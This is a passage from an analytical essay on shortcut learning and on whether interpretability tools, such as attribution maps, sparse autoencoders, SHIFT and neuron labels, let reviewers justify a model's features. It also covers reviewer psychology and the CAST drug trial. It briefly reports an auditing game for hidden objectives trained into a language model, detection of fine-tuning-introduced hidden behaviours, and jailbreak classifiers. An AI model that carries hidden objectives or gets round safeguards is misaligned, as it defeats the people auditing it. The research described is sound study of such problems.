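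They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, and the third version had no watermarks. They trained image classifiers on each version and tested them on all three.

| Trained on | AUC on confounded images | AUC on balanced images | AUC on images without watermarks |
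|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Only the models trained on confounded images did much worse when the watermark stopped predicting the animal, so they had learned the shortcut. If attribution maps show what a model has learned, the maps for those models should give the watermark far more importance than the maps for the others.

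Clark and colleagues divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. With five attribution methods, the ratio was around 2 when the test image had a watermark and around 1 when it did not, whichever collection the model had trained on. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the model had trained on confounded or balanced images explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark's importance was highest for models that had never seen one in training. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model, produced similar importance maps.

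The researchers then reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures contained the same information and the classifiers performed about as well as before. But two of the methods now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, and Integrated Gradients mostly showed the same reversal. This is probably partly because Integrated Gradients multiplies a pixel's accumulated gradient by the pixel's distance from a baseline, usually zero, so pixels stored as large numbers tend to score highly.

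A second experiment changed the lightness of whole images instead of adding a local mark. Clark and colleagues took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, then darkened half of the animal images and brightened half of the vehicle images. Models trained on these had an AUC of 0.97 on similar images but 0.64 when lightness no longer depended on the class. Four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brighter images and less in darker ones, regardless of how the model had been trained. Deconvolution came closer to the desired behaviour, giving extra importance to both darkened and brightened images only when the model had learned to use lightness.

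Every method gave the watermark slightly more importance in models that had learned the shortcut, so training had a small effect. Clark and colleagues tested one standard type of network with default settings, and other combinations may do better. But five methods highlighted the watermark even in models that had not learned the shortcut, which shows why agreement between methods is not enough. Schuster and Boge (2025) warn in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that several methods can give the same explanation and all be wrong.

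### Changing the image until the prediction changes

DeGrave's audit of five skin-cancer classifiers, including two smartphone apps, used counterfactual images, which are altered versions of a photograph that change the model's prediction. For each classifier, a generative model learned to produce two realistic versions of the same photograph, one that the classifier scored as more benign and one that it scored as more malignant. Two dermatologists independently compared thousands of these pairs in random order and described the differences in their own words.

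Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, which was reassuring because dermatologists use it too. But the pairs also differed in the skin around the lesion, including its hair, brown spots and pinkness. An overall pink tint, which probably reflects the lighting or camera settings, made one classifier's predictions more benign and another's more malignant.

The team checked this by shifting the colour of 20,260 photographs and recording how the predictions changed. The predictions shifted in the same directions the dermatologists had seen. Nobody had given the dermatologists a list of suspected shortcuts, so this is the kind of discovery the proposal needs. A saliency map would probably have missed the tint, because the tint covers the whole image.

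The method is laborious and misses some features. It required ten generative models, one for each combination of classifier and image collection. DeGrave notes that the generators may be unlikely to change some features, such as the size of a lesion, and that the audit gives little information about features that are rare in the photographs, such as sutures. The dermatologists usually agreed on the direction of a feature's effect but not on how often it appeared, so the results don't rank the features precisely. The dermatologists might also overlook a pattern that people have no concept for.

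Better image generators will help with some of this. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* reports that eye specialists could hardly distinguish counterfactual retinal images from real ones. But realism is not enough. DeGrave found that an earlier version of the skin-image technique could change features that the classifier ignored, because they tended to accompany features it used. The team had to change how they trained the generator to prevent this.

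### Searching the training data for candidates

An auditor can also look for shortcuts in the data before examining any classifier. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) does this with a network that compresses each image into 10 or 32 numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. Training encourages each number to represent a separate property, such as colour or position.

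The software ranks the numbers by how strongly they relate to the label. One ranking uses the distance between a number's distributions for different classes, and another uses the weights of a simple classifier trained on all the numbers. The software then varies each of the highest-ranked numbers while holding the rest fixed, and displays the resulting images. A person looks at what changes and decides whether it is a legitimate feature.

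Müller and colleagues tried this on six datasets. In photographs of lemons sorted by quality, one number controlled the zoom. Close-up shots tended to show bad lemons and distant shots good ones. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported this shortcut before. The method also picked out the patient's position in a COVID-19 X-ray collection and the silence at the start of speech recordings. In every dataset the shortcut was among the three highest-ranked numbers, so the reviewer had only a few to check.

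Most of these shortcuts were already known, which makes them easier to recognise in a slightly altered picture. The numbers also don't always separate one property from another. In the COVID-19 images, the patient's position and the appearance of the lungs changed together, so a reviewer had to decide which mattered. Müller and colleagues argue that a human judge is necessary because the software has only the statistics of the dataset. It can establish that zoom predicts the quality label, but a person has to know that changing the camera's position doesn't affect the lemon's quality.

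The search also finds only patterns that a classifier could exploit, without showing whether a particular classifier does. A developer who finds the zoom pattern could enlarge photographs of good lemons and see whether the classifier begins to reject them. If it does, the developer knows of a specific feature to justify or remove. Even if it doesn't, the classifier may still rely on something that the 10 numbers don't measure.

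## Reading features inside the network

Attribution methods are poor at revealing shortcuts that nobody suspects, so researchers have also looked for features in a network's internal activity, where they might find ones nobody had thought of. Most of this work is on language models, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represent each token as a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer.

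Each neuron produces one number in this activity. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, and no developer could write a single causal justification for that. The leading explanation, superposition, was that a network with too few neurons for its concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

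### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to split the first one's activity into more readable features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the split as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_n v_n + b + ε

Here x is the list of numbers for one token. Each v is a feature's direction, a fixed list of the same length as x, and each f, which is never negative, is how active that feature is on this token. The constant b is the same for every token, and ε is the part of x that the autoencoder doesn't reproduce. There are far more features than numbers in x (64 times as many for one of the models Marks and colleagues studied), but nearly all the features are inactive on any given token.

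To train the autoencoder, researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record x at each token. The autoencoder works out the f values from x and then rebuilds x from them. The training algorithm adjusts both steps to reduce a penalty of the form

‖ε‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild x exactly from 3 units of the first feature and 4 of the second, or from 5 units of the third. The activity penalty is 7λ in the first case and 5λ in the second, so training favours using one feature instead of two. If mentions of nurses produce the activity (3, 4), the third feature responds to nurses. The autoencoder learns this feature without the list of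 concepts that a test like TCAV requires.

The features come without names. To label one, a person or another language model reads the passages where the feature is most active and describes what they have in common. The words that the feature makes the model more likely to produce also help with labelling.

A label describes when a feature is active, but the model may not be using the feature for the task in question. To find out, researchers set that feature's f to zero, leave everything else alone (including ε), and let the model finish its computation. If m is some measure of the output, such as the probability of the answer "nurse", then

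effect = m(feature off) − m(feature on)

If switching the feature off lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the model was using it. Repeating this for thousands of features is slow, so Marks and colleagues used gradients to estimate all the effects at once, much as a saliency map does for pixels. The simplest estimate was accurate except in the earliest parts of the network, where averaging the gradients over ten steps worked better.

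A large effect is good evidence that the model uses a feature, but a small one is weaker evidence that it doesn't. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes cases in which researchers removed a component that seemed causally important and the behaviour did not change, because other parts of the network could also produce it. A model with two routes to the same shortcut could pass this test on each route.

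### SHIFT: removing the features a reviewer rejects

Marks and colleagues built these steps into a procedure called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), which is the closest thing to the proposal in practice. They trained classifiers on professional biographies to tell professors from nurses. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

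Each classifier was linear and took the internal activity of a language model as its input, either Pythia-70M or the larger Gemma-2-2B. The researchers found the features with the most influence on the classifier's accuracy, 67 for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. They read the passages that activated each feature, looked at its effect on the output, and judged whether it was relevant to identifying a profession. They rejected 55 of the 67 and 43 of the 46, including features that promoted words associated with women. Finally, they switched off the rejected features and retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

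The table gives percentage accuracy on the balanced test data. The "gender" columns compare the classifier's answers with the person's gender instead of their profession, so 50 is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Pythia, profession | Pythia, gender | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, profession | Gemma, gender | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
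| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Same number of random features off | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Rejected features off | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Rejected features off, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

After retraining, the classifiers did about as well as ones trained on balanced data, although their own training data included no male nurses or female professors. Marks and colleagues also used the balanced labels to pick out the features most responsible for the gender bias. Switching those off gave 88.5% for Pythia and 80.8% for Gemma before retraining, and switching off features chosen by human judgement worked about as well.

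This is good evidence for Recovery and Benefit in a small classifier. Its implications for requiring a causal justification are less clear, because the reviewers asked whether each feature was relevant to the task. A developer could truthfully explain that most nurses are women, so a biography that uses "she" is more likely to be a nurse's. That link holds in many places where someone might use the classifier, so a reviewer who asked only for a conserved path might have approved the gender features. The actual reviewers rejected the gender features because they already had a view about what a profession classifier should use.

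They also knew what the shortcut was because they had put it there. Marks and colleagues say SHIFT can be used without knowing the unintended signal in advance, but this experiment could not test that. In a 2025 online discussion, Marks was unsure whether such methods help people discover a spurious correlation, and thought the more impressive result was removing a known one without any labelled data that separated gender from profession.

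The task may also have been too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that most of the improvement for Pythia came from 10 features at the point where the model first converts words into numbers. Switching off those alone gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for all 55. Without the autoencoder, deleting pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and training a classifier on an early layer of Pythia gave 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% for the worst group. The same deletion gave only 86.5% accuracy when the classifier was trained on the layer that Marks and colleagues had used.

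Someone has to know that gender is the problem before deleting gendered words, whereas a reviewer might notice it while reading a list of features. But a shortcut made of a few dozen recognisable words is about the easiest kind to notice. Marks accepted that the result weakened the case that SHIFT would work on harder shortcuts, but maintained that the approach could still help where no simpler remedy exists.

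### Finding shortcuts that nobody planted

Sparse autoencoders have exposed some shortcuts that researchers did not know about. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a dataset for telling human writing from text by ChatGPT-3.5. One feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, so a reviewer who read its label would have rejected it. The researchers then checked the data and found that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

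However, the researchers found the same thing with a simpler method. They trained an ordinary linear classifier on the model's activity and ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text, where it was most active on punctuation.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a similar experience while training classifiers to recognise requests for harmful help. Their harmful and harmless examples came from different collections, like the X-rays of ill and healthy patients used to train the COVID-19 models. Using autoencoder features, the team quickly found formatting differences between the collections, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them. They thought they could probably have found the differences without an autoencoder, given more time.

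These were quirks of a dataset. In 2025 Anthropic researchers tried something harder, an auditing game in which teams looked for a hidden objective that others had trained into a language model. Autoencoder-based techniques seemed at first to work best. Marks, who worked on the game, later reported that semantic search, which searches the training data by meaning, was a good alternative. Marks took this to mean that people could learn more from training data, without looking inside the model, than the researchers had realised.

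A developer who holds the training data may do well to search it before reading the model's internal features. An outside auditor who can inspect the model but not its training data can't do that search, and so has more reason to read the features.

### Labels that are wrong or too broad

A reviewer approves or rejects a feature by its label, which can be wrong. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a single feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatically generated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a reviewer would have rejected it.

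A label can also be accurate but too broad. Another task was to detect the phrase "living room", and a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" did so with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the text into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase. No reviewer would have objected to using this feature, since its label matched the task. The feature failed because it was narrower than its label, and a causal account of living rooms would not reveal that.

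Kantamneni and colleagues also tried an automatic version of the review in SHIFT. For each of three tasks, OpenAI's o1 ranked eight features by the relevance of their labels, marking down any that looked spurious, and the researchers dropped the lower-ranked ones. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUC on altered test data by 0.024 in the living-room task and 0.052 in another, a small part of the AUC lost when the data changed. They concluded that spurious correlations were not the main reason for the failures, since even the relevant features often failed to generalise.

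Their wider results were negative too. They collected 113 classification tasks and tested whether adding classifiers built on autoencoder features to a set of standard methods improved performance. The new classifiers scored highest on the validation data for 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average performance on the test data. The new classifiers gave no consistent benefit when examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. On the eight tasks with altered test data, they often did worse than an ordinary linear classifier.

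Smith and colleagues found much the same with harmful requests. They trained classifiers on some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, and tested them on others. The ordinary linear classifier was nearly perfect on both. Classifiers restricted to a handful of autoencoder features were nearly perfect on the familiar jailbreaks but worse on the new ones, although the team had expected a short list of readable features to generalise better. They decided to work on other methods for a while, but still recommended autoencoders for exploring unexplained behaviour.

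Marks objected that even a perfect list of a model's features might not produce a better classifier, so these experiments are weak evidence of whether the list is right. The objection is reasonable, and the proposal doesn't depend on autoencoders making good classifiers. However, it requires a complete list, and the current one leaves out a remainder, ε, which no one can review because it has no label. When Marks and colleagues removed this remainder from the main stream of activity between layers, the model's performance on a grammar task collapsed. A requirement to justify every labelled feature would miss a shortcut in the remainder.

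### Convincing explanations of random networks

These methods can also produce sensible-looking features from a network that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compared autoencoders trained on ordinary language models with others trained on models with random weights. In many settings, the automatic labels scored about as well for the random models. A high score therefore does not show that the autoencoder has found features the model learned to use.

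In a 2009 experiment, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues showed something similar in AI by feeding 300 film-review sentences to a language model with random weights. Several patterns in the model's activity were significantly correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier could partly predict from the activity whether it was.

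Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on a copy of the network with randomised weights, and accepting a finding only if it is clearly stronger in the trained network. A developer required to justify a feature could submit both sets of results. But Méloux and colleagues consider this a very weak test. They also want researchers to test an explanation against serious rivals and state how uncertain it is, because several incompatible explanations may fit a network's behaviour equally well. Hill asked epidemiologists to consider rival explanations too.

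### Are single neurons readable after all?

Late in 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

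Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools, better-designed models, and a mistake about what mixed neurons are doing. A neuron that starts by detecting the letters "iy" may grow to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who sees only the end result would think the neuron responded to unrelated things. The estimate comes from a preliminary audit and depends on the auditor's threshold for ignoring weak responses and on what counts as one job.

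Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested descriptions of neurons by using them to make predictions. Given only a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. They also switched neurons off and substituted the strong activity that the descriptions predicted, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. These tests are harder to pass with a plausible but wrong label. They accept that some neurons have unrelated roles.

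In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron helped a model produce the name "John" in answer to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's existing automatic description covered only what activated it and did not mention John. A reviewer needs to know what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it, because the effect on the output is what needs justifying.

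In 2025, Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. They counted any single number in the model's activity as a neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied the hidden units of multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers and found that explanations built from these units need no more parts than explanations built from autoencoder features. If these units are interpretable, an auditor doesn't need to train an autoencoder. Reconstruction error would no longer leave part of the model's activity unexplained, and there would be no doubt about whether a feature belongs to the model or to the autoencoder.

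Readable neurons may also help auditors discover hidden behaviours. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in a model that had received extra training with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the extra training had introduced. The comparison requires a copy of the original model, which a developer would normally have but an outside auditor might not. Single neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

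But a shortcut can be spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. A reviewer who looked at them one at a time might approve each one and still miss what they do together. Better labels also wouldn't settle the argument about gender and nursing, since the reviewers in SHIFT already understood those features.

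### What "justify every feature" could mean for a general model

The reviewers in SHIFT had to review 113 features across two classifiers, each of which distinguished between two professions. Researchers have trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on one layer of a commercial language model. At ten minutes a feature, reviewing all 34 million would take about 5.7 million hours, or 2,800 years for one person working full time.

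A developer could try to review only the features that are important on a given piece of text. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the parts of a model that were in use, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in tests of 23 open models of different sizes. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. The review would therefore grow with the model even if developers ignored the unimportant features.

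Language models can write the labels, and perhaps draft the justifications too. That would solve the problem of time, but someone would still have to decide which of the millions of plausible accounts to believe, because the random networks show that the process can produce descriptions even when there is nothing to describe.

A general language model has no single target, which is a harder problem than the number of its features. It first learns to predict the next token, and almost any feature has a sound justification for that target. The gender features help to predict whether the next word in a biography is "he" or "she", and will keep doing so wherever people write biographies in English. If an employer then uses the model to sort applications for nursing jobs, the same features become a shortcut. The developer can't justify each feature just once, because the justification depends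 on both the feature and the use. With 34 million features and a hundred uses, the developer would have 3.4 billion pairs to consider.

The demand becomes manageable if it applies to one decision at a time. An employer sorting applications could find the features whose removal changes the ranking, and justify those for that purpose. SHIFT took this approach, which keeps the list short enough for a person to read. The review would miss any feature that was inactive on the applications it used. For example, a hidden rule about a rare phrase would have no visible effect until an applicant used that phrase.

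## How well people judge whether a causal story is true

This defence depends on reviewers being able to tell a sound causal account from an invented one. Psychologists have studied a closely related ability since the 1970s, often by asking people to explain a result, sometimes a false one.

### Explaining an invented result

In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), Anderson, Lepper and Ross gave Stanford students invented descriptions of two firefighters, one successful and one not, with each man's answers to five questions about whether to take a risk. The successful firefighter had made the risky choices in the version given to half of the students, and the cautious ones in the version given to the rest.

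Students easily explained either pattern. Those who had read about a successful risk-taker often described a firefighter who braves danger to rescue people while a timid colleague stands by. Those who had read the reverse described a firefighter who weighs the risks before acting while a reckless colleague endangers everyone.

In a second experiment, with 60 students, the researchers varied whether students wrote an explanation and whether they then learned that the cases were fictitious. At the end, all the students gave their own opinion of real firefighters, including an estimate of how often good and bad ones would choose the risky option on five new questions. The table shows the average estimate for good firefighters minus the average for bad ones, in percentage points.

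| What the students did | Read that risk-takers succeed | Read that cautious people succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the cases and never learned they were false | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Explained the cases, then learned they were false | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Learned they were false without explaining them | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

If the students had discarded the false evidence, the gap would have fallen to about zero. Instead, 45% of it remained among those who had only read the cases, and 84% among those who had also explained them. Each group had only ten students, and on one of the other two measures the effect of explaining was not statistically significant by itself.

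When the researchers asked, none of the students doubted that the cases were false. Yet one who had read about the successful risk-taker worried that the experiment would fail because "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative". Anderson and colleagues accept that keeping a belief can be reasonable even after learning that the case behind it was false, since a fictitious case can remind someone of a real cause. But the two groups ended up with opposite beliefs, so at least one group was wrong.

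Because people can explain a link in either direction, an explanation gives a reviewer little information. Bayes' rule shows how little:

odds that the feature is reliable, after reading = odds before × P(plausible account | reliable) / P(plausible account | shortcut)

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 70% chance that a feature is reliable, and that developers can write a plausible account for 95% of reliable features and 80% of shortcuts. Reading a plausible account should then raise the reviewer's estimate only to about 73%. If the police department's hiring model had favoured slow music instead of fast, the department could have explained this by saying that calm people make steady officers.

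### Why a reported result seems obvious

A reviewer usually learns what the model relies on before considering whether it makes sense, and this order matters. In 1977 Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff examined the common complaint that research had only found the obvious. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes how participants read about the designs of several experiments, then either learned the results or considered the same results as possibilities. Those who knew the results found them less surprising and thought them more likely to recur if someone repeated the experiment, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias.

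The effect has held up fairly well. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, part of a public record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 1977 study, which succeeded with 608 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations, so a typical person who knew a result rated it as more predictable than did about two-thirds of the people who didn't. Fischhoff's original hindsight experiment of 1975 has a weaker record. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication and two failures.

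Giving people an explanation can make a result seem more obvious. Munnich and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Wong, who described 12 studies of teaching methods and gave participants either the real outcome or its opposite. Participants rated an outcome as more obvious when it came with an explanation. Maguire and colleagues had people read about someone who overslept before an important meeting. Readers were less surprised when told that a power cut had stopped the alarm than when they had to think of a reason themselves. A reviewer who reads a developer's account is likewise given an explanation rather than having to think of one.

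Munnich and colleagues' own two experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students, found little sign of either effect. One possible reason is that the groups were small for detecting an effect of 0.40. Every participant also had to explain how the study could have come out differently before rating the result, and Munnich and colleagues suggest that this may have removed the bias they were trying to measure.

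### Overrated understanding

People also overestimate how well they understand causes. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. The participants then explained step by step how four of the things worked and rated themselves again. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) recounts that the ratings fell. They fell further for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and later researchers put its size at about 0.49 standard deviations.

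Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, replicated the illusion in three preregistered experiments. They also found that trying to explain one thing, such as how a zipper works, made people less confident that they understood unrelated things, such as how snow forms.

Part of the illusion comes from confusing what something does with how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works but wants to know how to connect it to a phone, not how short-range radio carries sound. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, asked some of 83 students to rate their general understanding of various devices and others to rate their understanding of how the devices physically work. The second group overrated themselves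 much less, and for a hand-operated air pump the illusion disappeared.

A reviewer may say that a link between lung opacity and COVID-19 makes sense simply because it is familiar. A review form would probably give a better idea of what the reviewer knows if it asked for the steps by which an infection makes part of an X-ray cloudy.

Choosing expert reviewers may not solve the problem. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field of study, but not their ability to explain everyday topics. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may overestimate their understanding too. A radiologist knows far more than a layperson about what can appear on an X-ray, but may be too confident about why a particular feature predicts a disease.

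People who become less confident also don't necessarily change their minds. A 2013 study reported that people held more moderate political views after trying to explain how a policy would work. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* describes three attempted replications, with 306, 405 and 343 participants, none of which found a significant effect on the key measures. Reviewers who discover that they can't explain a feature might still approve it.

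### A mechanism that misled doctors

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These patients are more likely to die suddenly from an arrhythmia, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed that the drugs would save lives. According to Wiki Journal Club, earlier studies had been too small to show whether they did.

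The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to find out. Researchers at 27 centres began randomly assigning patients to encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo in June 1987, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and randomised only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. By the end of March 1989 they had tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and randomised 1,727. They had therefore checked the first step of the mechanism, that the drugs suppress extra beats, in every patient they randomised.

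In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the results so far. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* describes the board's surprise at finding that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on the matching placebo. The researchers stopped giving both drugs. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count:

| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
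|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

Over an average of ten months, the drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. In *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, Pratt and Moye note that deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were 3.6 times as common with the drugs as with placebo in the first results. The researchers continued the trial of moricizine until August 1991, then stopped it early because too many patients on that drug were also dying.

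Doctors were right that patients with extra beats died more often and that the drugs suppressed the beats. But nobody had established that suppressing the beats with these drugs would prevent deaths. The beats might have been a sign of a damaged heart rather than a cause of death, or the drugs might have done some other harm that outweighed any benefit. When the researchers published the final results, they still did not know why the patients had died.

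Extra beats could still have been a sound feature for a model that predicted deaths among untreated patients. The same model would have dangerously underestimated the risk of death for patients taking flecainide, because they lacked extra beats. A reviewer who accepted the doctors' story about extra beats would have had no reason to expect this failure.

Doctors have also dismissed a mechanism that turned out to be real. In the early 1980s two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, proposed that a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* was a cause of stomach ulcers. Most doctors blamed acid and stress, and many thought bacteria could not live in stomach acid. Marshall swallowed a culture of the bacterium and developed an inflamed stomach. Trials later showed that antibiotics could cure ulcers and make them much less likely to return, and Warren and Marshall received a Nobel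 Prize in 2005. A reviewer in 1980 would probably have approved a model that predicted ulcers from stress and rejected one that used signs of bacterial infection.

### When a mechanism counts as evidence

Some philosophers nevertheless think that doctors need to know about mechanisms. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires both evidence that the cause changes how often the effect happens and evidence that a mechanism connects them. This is called the Russo–Williamson thesis. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other, because a statistical link may reflect a confounder, and a mechanism may have no overall effect if another mechanism cancels it out. The arrhythmia drugs had evidence of a mechanism in their favour, but no good statistics on deaths.

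Pott's discovery about chimney sweeps seems to count against the thesis, since he was right about soot without knowing how it caused cancer. A defender can reply that soot collected in the folds of skin where the cancers grew, which was some evidence of a mechanism even though nobody could describe it. On this reading, the thesis requires evidence of a mechanism but not a complete account of one.

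The thesis gives the proposal some support, because a trained model already has statistical evidence in its favour and a developer who adds a mechanism seems to supply what is missing. But Russo and Williamson ask for evidence of a mechanism, and a plausible story counts as evidence only if its steps have support from something other than the association it is meant to explain. Pathologists can examine infected lungs and see the fluid that makes them look cloudy on an X-ray, whether or not any model uses opacity. The police department's story about music has no such support, since its only basis is that song choice predicted job performance.

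Knowing the mechanism behind a finding is especially useful for judging whether it will hold elsewhere, which a causal justification must also establish. If doctors know that fluid in the lungs causes opacity on an X-ray, they have a reason to expect opacity in patients at a hospital that supplied no data. They would still need to check whether anything at the new hospital interferes, such as a treatment that clears the fluid before the X-ray.

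### How clinicians read a model's explanation

People may also mistake a description of the model for a causal account of the disease. CHAI gives the example of software reporting that low blood pressure contributed most to a prediction of sepsis. A clinician might naturally conclude that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure and treat the patient urgently. CHAI presents this as a risk that some researchers expect, and suggests that clinicians could avoid it once they understood the distinction.

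It is easy to mistake Shapley values for evidence of causation, even when writing about causation. *The Causal Plausibility Decision in Healthcare* (Rajput, Kaltoft and Dowie, 2022) discusses SHAP, a program that calculates these values, using a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The paper warns that the values do not explain how the model reached its results, but also describes them as information about "what the program has found to cause what", which they cannot show.

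In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong predictions. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute breathing failure, and asked for diagnoses. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. They were then shown predictions from either a standard model or one with a deliberate bias, such as predicting pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Some predictions came with a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

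| Help the clinicians received | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps showed the clinicians what the biased model was responding to, but they reduced the eleven-point loss it caused by only about two points, and that difference was not statistically significant. A written causal account might help more than a heat map, since it would have to include a reason why age should indicate pneumonia. But it might also make the wrong prediction more convincing, because pneumonia is more common in old people.

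In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, the people who clearly rejected flawed models had a warning as well as an explanation, and clinicians in a busy hospital may have neither.

### Who writes the account

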